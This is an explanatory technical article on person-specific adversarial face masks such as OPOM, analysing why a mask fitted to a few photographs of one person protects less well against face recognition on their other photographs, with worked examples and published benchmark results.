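# Individual universality of adversarial face masks: why a mask fitted to a few photographs of one person fails on others

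## What a person-specific mask is and how its protection is measured

A person-specific mask is a small pattern of pixel changes that someone computes once, from a few photographs of their own face, and then adds to every photograph of themselves before sharing it. The changes are slight enough that the picture looks much the same to a human viewer, but they are meant to make face recognition software match the photograph to strangers instead of to other pictures of the same person. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022), short for "one person one mask", proposed masks of this kind for face recognition. Other papers call them cloaks or class-wise masks. It is hard to make a mask that also works on photographs that weren't used to compute it, taken from other angles, in other light or with another expression. A mask's individual universality is how well it works on these photographs.

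Face search engines are the main reason to want such a mask. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Koever, 2026) describes how a PimEyes user uploads a single photograph and within seconds gets similar faces from across the web, with links to where each one appeared. The site compares the upload with billions of faces, and a subscriber in Germany pays €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, but PimEyes has stayed online. Germany named an enforcing authority only in the summer of 2026, and the authority would not comment to Koever on any proceedings. Cushing and Masnick report on the news site Techdirt that Clearview AI runs a similar database and that its customers include US immigration enforcement.

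### From a photograph to a list of matches

A recognition system first finds the face in a photograph and locates a few landmarks on it, usually five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that these points fall at about the same pixel positions every time. *ArcFace*, by Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), describes a recognition model that uses aligned crops of 112 by 112 pixels. Face privacy researchers use this model more than any other, according to *Face De-Identification*, a survey by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026).

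A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding, which in ArcFace contains 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) illustrates how much information is lost along the way by following a surveillance image from about two million pixel values to 12,544 aligned pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one similarity score.

The 512 numbers are useful because the network is trained on millions of labelled photographs to place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart. ArcFace does this using angles. It rescales every embedding to the same length, so that all of them lie on a sphere in 512 dimensions and differ only in direction, and it gives each person in the training data a central direction. Training reduces the angle between a photograph's embedding and its person's central direction from around 90 degrees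 to around 30. The engineers then remove the last layer, which holds the central directions. The remaining network can embed anybody's face, including the faces of people who were not in the training data.

Two faces are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers use straight-line distance instead. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank matches in the same order.

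The photograph to be identified is the probe, and the stored photographs with known labels are the gallery. A face search engine embeds its whole gallery in advance, embeds the probe when it arrives, and returns the K gallery images most similar to it (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Protego*). It returns K images even if the person is not in the gallery, so an operator who wants to know whether the best match is real usually adds a threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match to count.

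Similarity scores shift with image quality and with the make-up of the gallery, so a fixed threshold can reject people it should match. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold on good-quality police photographs and then degraded the probes. At the worst quality, the threshold accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery. A claim that a mask pushes scores "below the threshold" therefore depends heavily on which threshold is used, and tests of masks mostly use rank instead.

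### Perturbations, and three kinds of mask

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, hard for people to notice, that is designed to make a neural network give a wrong output. For face privacy, *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) treats finding this change as a constrained optimisation problem. Given a recognition model f and a photograph x, the goal is to find the change Δ, of size at most ε, that moves the embedding f(x + Δ) as far as possible from the original identity.

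The usual way to solve this is in small steps. Because the network is differentiable, software can compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value would move the embedding further away. It shifts every value one small step in the direction that does so, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Zhong and Deng start from random noise and take 16 such steps.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, usually caps the largest change to any pixel value, written ‖Δ‖∞. A common setting is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. An aligned colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so even this small budget allows an enormous number of patterns. A larger budget moves the embedding further but makes the pattern easier to see. Wang and colleagues allow 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 16 on the scale to 255 and twice what Zhong and Deng allow.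 A higher protection rate at twice the budget is weak evidence that a method is better.

An image-specific mask is a perturbation computed separately for each photograph. It protects strongly because the optimisation can use everything particular to that photograph, such as the pose, the shadows or hair over one eye.

The opposite extreme is a mask for everyone, a single pattern that goes onto any face. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for ordinary image classifiers. They computed one pattern from 10,000 images, and on one network it changed the predicted label of 93.7% of images not used to compute it.

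A person-specific mask is one fixed pattern that only has to work for one person's face, so it falls between a mask made for a single image and a mask made for everyone. Zhong and Deng compared all three kinds and found that image-specific masks protected best, person-specific masks came second, and masks for everyone protected least.

A person-specific mask therefore gives somewhat less protection than image-specific masks, and its main advantage is speed. Zhong and Deng timed three image-specific methods at 1.65, 2.35 and 3.50 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor, and at 6.69, 10.88 and 41.20 seconds on an ordinary processor. These delays are a nuisance for a holiday album and a much bigger problem for video. One minute of video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, which would take about 41 minutes to process with the fastest method on a graphics processor and about 17 hours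 with the slowest on an ordinary one. Once a person-specific mask exists, the software can apply it to a new photograph without further optimisation, by adding one array of numbers to another.

Person-specific masks are also better for privacy. Few people own the hardware or software to compute masks, so a server would probably do it. The user would have to send the server every new photograph unprotected to get image-specific masks, but only one small batch, once, to get a person-specific mask. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reduces the batch to one photograph. Its system, FaceCloak, uses that photograph to generate synthetic pictures of the same person and computes the mask on them.

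### The problem as Zhong and Deng set it

In symbols, the task is to find one perturbation Δ such that

D( f(X_i + Δ), f_X ) > t for every photograph X_i of the person, subject to ‖Δ‖∞ < ε.

Here X_i is any photograph of the person, and X without an index stands for all of them together. The function f is the recognition model, so f(X_i + Δ) is the embedding of the masked photograph. The feature subspace f_X is the region of embedding space that represents this person. D is the shortest distance from the masked embedding to that region, and t is the distance beyond which a recognition system stops treating two faces as the same person. The mask should put the embedding of every photograph farther than t from the person's region without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

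Nobody can check this condition directly, because three parts of it are unavailable. "Every photograph" includes photographs not yet taken, and the person supplies ten at most. The region f_X is also unknown. The model has probably never trained on this person and has no central direction for them, so the region has to be estimated from the same few photographs. Most of OPOM's method consists of ways to do this. Finally, f is usually secret, because a search engine does not publish its model. The mask-maker therefore fits the mask on a freely available surrogate model and hopes it also works on the target model, the one it is meant to defeat.

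Zhong and Deng draw two requirements from this. Individual universality means the mask must work on the person's other photographs, which vary in pose, illumination, expression and occlusion (anything that covers part of the face, such as sunglasses or a hand). Model transferability means the mask must work on recognition models other than the surrogate, which may differ from it in training data, training objective and architecture. The two are easy to confuse because, in actual use, a mask has to work on an unfamiliar photograph and an unfamiliar model at the same time.

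### The standard test

Zhong and Deng built two collections of photographs for their experiments. Privacy-Commons contains photos of ordinary people from a large public face database. Privacy-Celebrities contains photos of famous people, and its strangers are also celebrities, so that both sides of the comparison show the same kind of people.

| | Privacy-Commons | Privacy-Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
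| People to protect | 500 | 500 |
| Photographs per person for computing the mask | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| Further photographs per person for testing | 5 | 10 |
| Distractors (images of other people in the gallery) | 10,000 | 13,233 |
| Identification tests | 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 | 500 × 10 × 9 = 45,000 |

Zhong and Deng mask only the probe, the new photograph to be identified. They assume that the recognition service already holds old, unprotected photographs of the person, who wants new ones to stay unlinked to them. Wang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the masked photographs end up in the search engine's database. Both setups compare a masked face with an unmasked one, and the results change a good deal when both faces are masked.

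In one test, a person from Privacy-Commons has five test photographs, A to E. The tester puts A, without a mask, into the gallery with the 10,000 distractors, so the gallery holds 10,001 images and A is the only correct match. The tester then adds the person's mask to B, computes the masked photograph's embedding with the target model and ranks the whole gallery by similarity to that embedding.

In an example with invented numbers, B without its mask has a similarity of 0.62 to A, and the closest stranger reaches 0.35, so A ranks first and the system identifies the person. With the mask on, the similarity to A drops to 0.28, which means the angle between the two embeddings widens from about 52 degrees to about 74. Two strangers now score higher, and A ranks third. The mask succeeds by the top-1 measure because the best match is somebody else, but it fails by the top-5 measure because A is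 still among the first five results, where anyone looking through them would find it.

The tester repeats this with C, D and E as probes, then starts again with B in the gallery, and so on, which makes 20 tests per person. The protection success rate is the share of tests in which no photograph of the right person appears among the top 1, or the top 5, matches. The top-5 rate can never exceed the top-1 rate. Zhong and Deng wanted test photographs for which both rates are close to zero without masks, because a face that the system cannot recognise anyway needs no mask. The 10,000 tests are not independent, because they reuse the same 500 masks and 2,500 photographs.

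The invented example also shows that rank and threshold can give different results. An operator who accepted every match above 0.25 would still have A on the list of candidates, even though the test records a top-1 success. In the formal problem, the masked photograph would not have crossed the threshold t.

A mask succeeds in this test when the system matches the protected face to a stranger instead of the person, which can harm the stranger. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that a false match in a police search can end in a wrongful arrest, yet the protection success rate counts such a match as a full success. Wei and colleagues argue that a protected face should match nobody, so that the system neither identifies the real person nor implicates someone else.

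The size and make-up of the gallery also matter, and the test gallery probably differs from a real search engine's in two ways that have opposite effects. Pangelinan and colleagues worked with blurred and shrunken probes, not masked ones, but their figures give an idea of these effects. They counted how often ten separately trained models all agreed on who an enrolled person was. With moderately low-resolution probes, agreement rose from 78.1% to 88.6% when the gallery held four photographs of each person instead of one. It fell from 91.4% to 84.3% when the gallery grew from 2,500 people to 12,500, since more strangers means more lookalikes. A search engine may hold dozens of photographs of the person, which should make hiding harder than in a test with a single one, but it also holds millions of strangers, which should make hiding easier. A test with a gallery of 10,001 images can't show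 how these two effects balance.

Zhong and Deng computed their masks on three surrogate models that shared an architecture and training data but had different training objectives. They tested the masks on six target models, three that differed in training objective and three that differed in architecture. The success rates in their main results therefore depend on both requirements, and a mask's failure may be due to the new photograph or the new model. They ran a further analysis to measure the two separately. For transferability, they kept the photographs used to compute the mask and changed the model. For individual universality, they kept the surrogate as the target and changed the photographs, so that any loss of protection came from the photographs alone.

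## Why one fixed pattern works on some photographs of a person and not on others

A mask can fail on a new photograph even when the target is the same model used to compute the mask. This happens because a network's response to a small change in one pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so a pattern that lowers the similarity score on one photograph can leave it almost unchanged, or raise it, on another.

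### How far a mask can lower the score

Let s(x) be the cosine similarity between a photograph x and a stored, unmasked face of the same person. For a small mask Δ,

s(x + Δ) ≈ s(x) + v(x)·Δ.

Here v(x) is the gradient of the similarity at x. It has 37,632 entries, one for each colour value in the aligned crop, and each entry is the rate at which the similarity changes as that value increases. The dot product multiplies each entry by the mask's change to that value and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the score as linear near the photograph. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses the same approximation to build masks for ordinary image classifiers, but applies it to a hidden layer of the network instead of the final score.

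The gradient v(x) also equals J(x)ᵀg. The vector g is the embedding of the stored face, and J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each of the 512 embedding numbers changes with each pixel value. When the person uploads another photograph, g stays the same but J(x) changes.

An image-specific mask can lower the pixel value by ε wherever the entry of v(x) is positive and raise it by ε wherever the entry is negative. Each change then lowers the score, and the total drop is ε‖v(x)‖₁, where ‖v(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. To first order, no other pattern within the budget lowers the score more.

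A person-specific mask has its signs fixed in advance. On any given photograph some of them push the score down and the rest push it up. Let q be the share of the gradient's total weight, ‖v(x)‖₁, that lies where the mask pushes down. That part lowers the score by εq‖v(x)‖₁, the remainder raises it by ε(1 − q)‖v(x)‖₁, and the net drop is

ε‖v(x)‖₁(2q − 1).

Suppose, as an invented example with four pixel values, that the gradient on one photograph is (0.004, −0.001, 0.003, −0.002) and ε is 8. The best mask is (−8, +8, −8, +8), which lowers the score by 8 × 0.010 = 0.08. On a second photograph the gradient is (0.004, 0.001, 0.003, 0.002), so the mask's second and fourth signs are wrong. Those two pixels have 30% of the weight, so q is 0.70 and the same mask lowers the score by only 0.032.

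The formula assumes that the mask changes every value by the full ε. Zhong and Deng's procedure comes close to this. Each of its 16 steps moves each value by 1, which is just enough to go from −8 to 8, so a value whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout ends at −8 or 8.

At q = 0.5 the mask has no effect, and below 0.5 it makes the person easier to recognise. A random pattern has a q very close to 0.5. If an image-specific mask could lower the score by 0.80 and all 37,632 entries had equal weight, a mask with random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.004 in either direction, even though its noise would be just as visible.

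### An illustration with three photographs

The numbers in this table are invented. The system recognises the person at a similarity of 0.30 or more, and an image-specific mask could lower each photograph's score by 0.80.

| Photograph | Similarity without mask | q | Drop, 0.80 × (2q − 1) | Similarity with mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frontal, much like the fitting photographs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.06 | protected |
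| B: frontal, in unfamiliar light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 | recognised |
| C: profile | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.21 | protected |

C counts as protected and B does not, even though the mask transfers less well to C, because recognition of the profile in C was already weak. Without a mask, C cleared the threshold by only 0.15, compared with 0.40 for B. The mask therefore needs a q above only about 0.59 to succeed on C, compared with 0.75 on A and B.

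A protection success rate therefore depends on both how well the mask carries over and how firmly the system recognised the unmasked photograph. Zhong and Deng's requirement that the system recognise test faces without masks doesn't remove this problem, because C would meet that requirement. A cleaner measure of individual universality would divide the drop that the shared mask causes by the drop that an image-specific mask causes on the same photograph. To first order, that ratio is 2q − 1, which is 0.80 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C.

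Nobody appears to have published q, or any other measure of gradient agreement, for different photographs of one person. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the image and change the model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the gradients of pairs of models on handwritten digits. When the cosine between two models' gradients was higher, the perturbations optimised on those models were more alike. How well an attack transferred depended on both this cosine and the size of the target model's gradients, which correspond here to q and ‖v(x)‖₁.

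Work on masks for ordinary image classifiers shows that gradients also differ between images. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, measured the cosine similarity between gradients from successive optimisation steps, each using a different batch of images. The gradients agreed poorly when batches were small and better when they were large, as one would expect if averaging cancels what is peculiar to single images. Their images came from a thousand categories of object, so gradients for photographs of one face should agree better, though how much better is an open question.

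### What changes the gradient from one photograph to the next

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, studied which parts of a face ArcFace uses when it compares two photographs. They darkened random square patches of one photograph, recorded its similarity to the other, and repeated this 500 times. They then correlated each pixel's remaining brightness with the similarity score. The resulting maps mostly highlight the eyes, nose and mouth, but they differ between pairs. The model relied more on the cheek in one pair and on an open mouth in another. This variation is a reason to expect a lower q, but the maps can't measure q because they don't give the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

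A turned head is the clearest example. Alignment corrects for a tilted camera or a distant face, but not for a turned head, because turning moves near and distant parts of the face by different amounts. Suppose the eyes are 6 cm apart, the nose tip is 2.5 cm in front of them, and the eyes are 35 pixels apart in the crop. When the head turns by 30 degrees, the nose tip moves sideways by about seven pixels relative to the midpoint between the eyes, and the eyes move about five pixels closer together. No combination of shifting, scaling and rotating restores all of these positions, so part of a pattern fitted to the nose now lies on the cheek. These figures are calculated from rough face measurements and do not come from an experiment on masks.

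Published work supports the idea that the largest gradients follow the facial parts. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) computed a separate gradient map for each channel of a face model's deep features and found that each map highlights certain facial regions. If those regions move and the mask stays fixed, the signs of the mask and the gradient no longer match. Turning the head can also hide a region. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, ArcFace failed to match a frontal photograph with one taken from the side, and the map marked the left eye of the frontal face as dissimilar because the side view did not show it. A mask's changes to that eye in frontal photographs have no equivalent in the side view. Wang and colleagues likewise criticise earlier person-specific masks for assuming a frontal face, and they tie their own pattern to facial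 parts instead.

Face models also retain information about pose in their embeddings. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016) analysed two recognition networks and found that their features held accurate information about how far a head was turned sideways or tilted up or down. Photographs of one person in different poses therefore produce systematically different embeddings. This makes it plausible that their gradients also differ, but does not prove it, because two embeddings can differ while the network responds to a given pixel in much the same way.

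Expression has the least evidence of the four kinds of variation, and this account of it is mostly inference. A smile moves the lips, exposes the teeth, lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, but hardly moves the forehead or the bridge of the nose, so the mask should stop fitting in some areas and still fit in others. The mouth is one of the regions with the most weight, so a change there may weaken the mask more than its area suggests. Alignment also uses the corners of the mouth as landmarks, so when a smile spreads them apart, the scale and position of the whole face in the crop can change slightly.

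A change in lighting alters the gradient even though it doesn't move any part of the face. A network's units respond to local contrasts such as edges, and many output nothing when the contrast is too weak or runs in the wrong direction. Moving the light from the left to the right shifts the shadow to the other side of the nose, so different units are active and the same pixel change can have the opposite effect on the score. Overexposed regions also lose part of the mask, because a pixel value of 252, for example, can rise by only 3 before it reaches the maximum of 255.

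Researchers have documented how lighting affects embeddings and recognition, but not how it affects q. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) used laser scans of heads to vary light and viewpoint while keeping the face exactly the same. The network grouped the images by identity, then by illumination within each identity, and by viewpoint within each illumination. *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild* (2021) relit faces from the left, right, top and bottom and found clear changes in recognition performance. It explains the pattern by saying that, to a human viewer, light from above distorts a face least and light from below distorts it more. The survey *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) notes that shadows can hide the eyes, nose and mouth, and reports a test of two neural recognition algorithms in which accuracy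 fell significantly under moderately poor lighting and drastically under poor lighting.

Bad lighting probably lowers q, but it also lowers the similarity that the mask has to overcome, as with the profile in the example. A mask could therefore fail most often when the lighting differs from that in the photographs it was fitted to but is still good enough for strong recognition.

When something covers part of the face, the fitted signs no longer apply in the covered region. Suppose q is 0.90 on the uncovered parts of photograph A, sunglasses cover a region with 40% of the gradient's weight, and the mask does no better than chance there. The overall q falls to 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74. If the similarity without the mask stayed at 0.70, the masked photograph would score about 0.32 and the system would recognise the person.

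Occlusion affects the recognition model less than it affects the mask. Lu and colleagues found that ArcFace still matched partly covered faces, with slightly lower similarity, by relying on the parts that remained visible. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recognition models use information from the entire face, and that earlier work found them highly robust when the most important pixels are obscured. When sunglasses hide the eyes, a model can thus fall back on the chin and cheeks, but a fixed mask can't move its effect there. The weight that the model shifts to the visible parts may also have different signs than in the fitting photographs, which would lower q further. No published experiment seems to have checked this, though Zhong and Deng's failure cases do include occlusion, along with large poses and different illumination.

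### Overfitting to the fitting photographs

Photographs of one person call for different masks. A second problem is that the mask-maker sees only a few of them. The mask has 37,632 adjustable values, but ten photographs supply only ten similarity scores to lower, and a vast number of patterns lower all ten. During fitting, patterns that rely on features found in every picture of the person look as good as patterns that rely on a shadow, a collar or a strand of hair that happens to appear in these ten.

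A simple model separates the two problems. Suppose that the gradient at each photograph is the sum of a part common to all photographs of the person and a part peculiar to that photograph, that the peculiar parts are independent of one another, and that all entries follow bell curves. Let h be the correlation between the gradients of two photographs. The mask takes its signs from the sum of the gradients of n fitting photographs. Then

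2q − 1 = √(h + (1 − h)/n) on a fitting photograph, and

2q − 1 = h / √(h + (1 − h)/n) on a new one.

With an invented h of 0.30, and with the similarity of 0.70 and the largest drop of 0.80 from the earlier example, the model gives these values:

| Fitting photographs | q on fitting photographs | Their similarity with mask | q on new photographs | Their similarity with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
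| 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

A mask computed from ten photographs protects all ten but narrowly fails on new ones because it overfits. Using more photographs closes this gap, but it cannot raise q above about 0.77 because the remaining loss comes from real differences between the gradients. Even with unlimited photographs, one fixed pattern would still be much less effective than an image-specific mask.

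Under this model, ten photographs should also help less when they resemble one another. If all ten come from the same evening, the same lamp contributes to every gradient, and the fitting procedure can't separate its effect from that of the face. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* aims for high variety in the synthetic pictures it generates.

Experiments on ordinary image classifiers give conflicting results on how serious overfitting is. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to produce a single pattern for small pictures of ten kinds of object. The pattern fooled a classifier on 17.1% of unseen images when the network was trained on 50 images, and on 80.2% when it was trained on a fifth of the training set. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for one standard method on a large network called ResNet152. The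 pattern fooled it on 23.4% of unseen images when fitted to 500 images, and on 90.8% when fitted to 10,000.

That second comparison probably overstates the effect of overfitting. At the settings they describe, 20 passes through the images in batches of 250, the method takes 800 steps with 10,000 images and 40 with 500. If those settings stayed the same, some of the shortfall may come from stopping early. The network also mattered a great deal. With the same 500 images, the method reached 92.4% on AlexNet, an older and simpler network. On ResNet152, Liu and colleagues' own method raised the rate from 23.4% to 52.1% without additional images.

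Other studies needed far fewer images. Khrulkov and Oseledets fooled a classifier on about 60% of 50,000 images with a pattern computed from 64 images, and on 56% with one computed from 16. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the number of fitting images made little difference for two families of methods on another network, and that 100 images were enough for high fooling rates.

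How a method chooses its pattern may explain much of this disagreement. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the pattern that most disturbs a chosen layer of the network, and layers near the input worked best. They suggest that these layers detect edges and other simple features, which occur in every image. A method that attacks features shared by all images is less likely to fit the peculiarities of a few, however many pixel values it can adjust. In the model, this corresponds to a higher h.

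None of these figures carries over directly to faces. Photographs of one person are more alike than pictures of a thousand kinds of object, so fewer should be needed. But ten is fewer than any of the samples above, and a face mask has to move the embedding away from one particular person, whereas any change of label counts as fooling a classifier. For person-specific masks, *AdvCloak* (2023) varied the number of photographs given to each method, and its own two variants outperformed the others at every number, so how a method uses the photographs evidently matters as well as how many it gets.

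Zhong and Deng's results offer a rough check on how much of a mask's weakness comes from disagreement between faces and how much from overfitting. They ran the same basic objective once on each person's own photographs and once on the fitting photographs of all 500 people. A pattern fitted to thousands of photographs can hardly overfit, so its weakness should come mainly from disagreement. With an ArcFace surrogate and another ArcFace model as target, the personal masks reached a top-1 protection rate of 82.3% on Privacy-Commons, against 60.5% for the mask for everyone. On Privacy-Celebrities the gap was smaller, at 62.5% against 57.2%, and when the target was a MobileNet model the mask for everyone did better, with 58.8% against 50.0%. A mask fitted to many photographs, mostly of other people, can evidently protect someone better than one fitted to a few of their own, at least when the model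 is new as well as the photographs, as it was in all these tests.

### Where the first-order account breaks down

The straight-line approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes, but a useful mask has to change the score a lot. The approximation fails completely when the stored face is the photograph itself. The similarity is then 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient is zero and the formula predicts that no mask can have any effect. In reality the score falls in many directions, because its surface curves downward like the top of a hill. A fitting procedure that compares a photograph with its own masked version therefore has to start from a nonzero pattern, such as the random noise Zhong and Deng use.

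The gradient also changes as the mask grows. Each of the 16 steps uses the gradient at the photograph with the current mask applied, so q at the clean photograph describes only the start of the attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of tens of pairs of models through such an attack and found that, after some initial steps, the gradients within a pair could grow increasingly different. The same may happen between two photographs on one model, but this is a guess.

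Gradients can be unreliable even at a single point. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* warns that the derivative of a face model's score may fluctuate sharply at small scales. The gradients of two photographs that look nearly identical could then have many opposite signs, even if the photographs respond similarly to a mask of realistic size. The ratio of measured drops avoids this problem because it uses the scores themselves.

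Curvature can also make a shared mask stronger than the first-order account predicts. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, studied a classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. They first treated the boundary near each image as flat, so that the shortest route across it is a straight line at right angles to it. The direction of this line plays the role of the gradient. They proved that if these directions lie close to a space of only m dimensions, a shared perturbation exists, and the size it needs grows with √m. The size needed for random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is far larger than √m.

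*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves a related result for a method that stacks the gradients of many images and extracts the direction they have most in common. Both results fit the explanation given here, that a shared mask works to the extent that the images' gradients point in similar directions.

For deep networks, however, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the flat model could not explain why such small shared perturbations succeed, because its directions spread over too many dimensions. It also leaves out curvature. Along certain directions shared by most images, the boundary bends towards the image, so a shorter step crosses it. To test this, they computed the most strongly curved directions from 100 images and drew random patterns from the space those directions span. These patterns fooled a small network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at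 a fifth of the size that random noise would need. Patterns drawn from the flat model's directions fooled it less often.

If face recognition models have such curved directions in common across photographs of one person, a mask could work on a new photograph even with a mediocre q. Curvature can also make a mask less effective on new photographs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Generalization of Invisible Facial Privacy Cloak via Gradient Accumulation* that fitting can settle on a sharp optimum, where the mask loses much of its effect on a slightly different photograph.

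## How well masks carry over to unseen photographs

Zhong and Deng published the first measurements of person-specific face masks in 2022. Their masks hid ordinary people in about three quarters of the tests and celebrities in about three fifths. Each mask came from at most ten photographs and changed no pixel value by more than 8. The surrogate was a network trained with ArcFace's objective. The table gives protection success rates, in percent, for the convex-hull version of their method, which pushes masked photographs away from all weighted averages of the person's embeddings instead of from one embedding at a time.

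| Target model | Commons, top-1 | Commons, top-5 | Celebrities, top-1 | Celebrities, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 86.5 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| SFace | 82.7 | 76.5 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| SENet | 79.3 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CosFace | 76.8 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 47.3 |
| MobileNet | 70.5 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 43.1 |
| Inception-ResNet | 63.2 | 52.2 | 44.9 | 33.2 |
| Average | 76.5 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 48.2 |

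The top-1 rate on Privacy-Commons varies by 23 percentage points depending on the choice of target model alone. The ArcFace target probably resembles the surrogate most, since the two share a training objective, yet it still identified celebrities in 30% of the tests. Across the six targets, the celebrity's own photograph was among the first five results slightly more than half the time.

The 17-point gap between the two collections is too large to be chance. Even if all of a person's tests succeeded or failed together, an average over 500 people would have a standard error of only about two points. The gap also appears with every target, from 13 points for MobileNet to 21 for CosFace.

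Later methods have higher averages. *AdvCloak*, which trains a neural network to produce the masks, reached 79.8% on Privacy-Commons and 66.4% on Privacy-Celebrities with an ArcFace surrogate. To compare methods fairly, the paper scaled all masks to the same overall size, equivalent to changing every value in the crop by about 6. At that size, OPOM's convex-hull masks scored 71.3% and 58.0%. Both methods scored about 13 points lower on Privacy-Celebrities.

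*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* reports the most recent figures on the two collections, 85.4% and 80.9%, a gap of 4.5 points. They are not comparable with OPOM's. The FaceCloak masks may change selected pixels by up to 32 instead of 8, which makes hiding easier. The gallery contains all of the person's other photographs at once instead of one at a time, which makes hiding harder. The test also uses five photographs of each celebrity, where Zhong and Deng used ten. The paper's comparison on Privacy-Commons lists OPOM's results for a different surrogate under ArcFace, so it gives OPOM an average of 74.2% instead of 76.5%.

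### Why celebrities might be harder to protect

Zhong and Deng don't explain the gap, and their two collections differ in several ways. The number of test photographs is unlikely to be the cause, because each test has exactly one correct match in the gallery. Using ten photographs per person instead of five makes the average more precise but doesn't make any single test harder.

The galleries probably don't explain it either. Privacy-Celebrities has about a third more distractors, which gives strangers more chances to outrank the right person. Its distractors come from LFW, a collection with several photographs of some people, so it has fewer different strangers than images. This could offset the advantage of the larger gallery, but a 17-point drop would require a much larger effect. Nobody has run the same masks against both galleries, which would settle the question.

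A third possibility is that the models already recognise celebrities more firmly. Zhong and Deng left out anyone who appears in LFW or in MS-Celeb-1M, a large training collection, but they mention no such check for CASIA-WebFace, on which they trained their surrogates. If some of the 500 celebrities are in CASIA-WebFace, a model trained on it would have learned to place their photographs close together, and a mask would have to move them farther.

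The remaining explanation is that a celebrity's photographs vary more. An ordinary person's fifteen pictures may come from a few albums, often with the same glasses, haircut and lighting. A celebrity's pictures are more likely to span years of premieres, interviews and film roles. The fitting photographs would then represent the test photographs less well, and the gradients would be less similar. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because Zhong and Deng published no measure of how much each person's photographs vary.

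### What a mask for everyone achieves

Zhong and Deng's comparison of personal masks with a single mask for everyone helps to choose between these explanations. It uses their simplest personal mask, FI-UAP, which pushes the embedding of each masked photograph away from that of the unmasked original. The figures below are top-1 rates in percent, averaged over the six target models.

| Surrogate's training objective | Commons: personal mask | Commons: mask for everyone | Celebrities: personal mask | Celebrities: mask for everyone |
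|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 71.1 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| CosFace | 67.1 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Softmax | 68.3 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 44.3 |

The personal masks did 16 to 20 points worse on celebrities than on ordinary people. The masks made for everyone did about as well on both groups, and slightly better on celebrities with the ArcFace surrogate. If celebrities were recognised more firmly or their gallery were harder, both kinds of mask should have done worse. Greater variety among each person's photographs would mainly hurt the personal mask, which relies on ten photographs to represent one face. This suggests that variety is the main cause of the gap.

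Zhong and Deng computed a different shared mask for each collection, so comparing their results doesn't rule out that firmer recognition makes masks less effective. Photographs of different celebrities may resemble one another more, for instance because professionals took many of them with similar lighting and framing. A shared mask would then work unusually well on them, which could hide a loss from firmer recognition. To separate the two effects, someone would have to publish the similarity scores of the unmasked photographs in both collections, or test the same shared mask on both.

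In the same table, fitting the mask to the individual added 17 to 25 points on Privacy-Commons. On Privacy-Celebrities, it added eight points with the Softmax surrogate and about one point with ArcFace and CosFace, which is within sampling error.

Zhong and Deng also tested GD-UAP, a method that uses the person's photographs to excite every layer of the network as strongly as possible without targeting identity. With the same pixel limit and an ArcFace surrogate, it protected people in about 2% of the tests on Privacy-Commons and 6% on Privacy-Celebrities. Noise alone therefore can't explain how well the mask for everyone works. That mask must exploit features that the recognition models use to tell faces apart and that many faces share.

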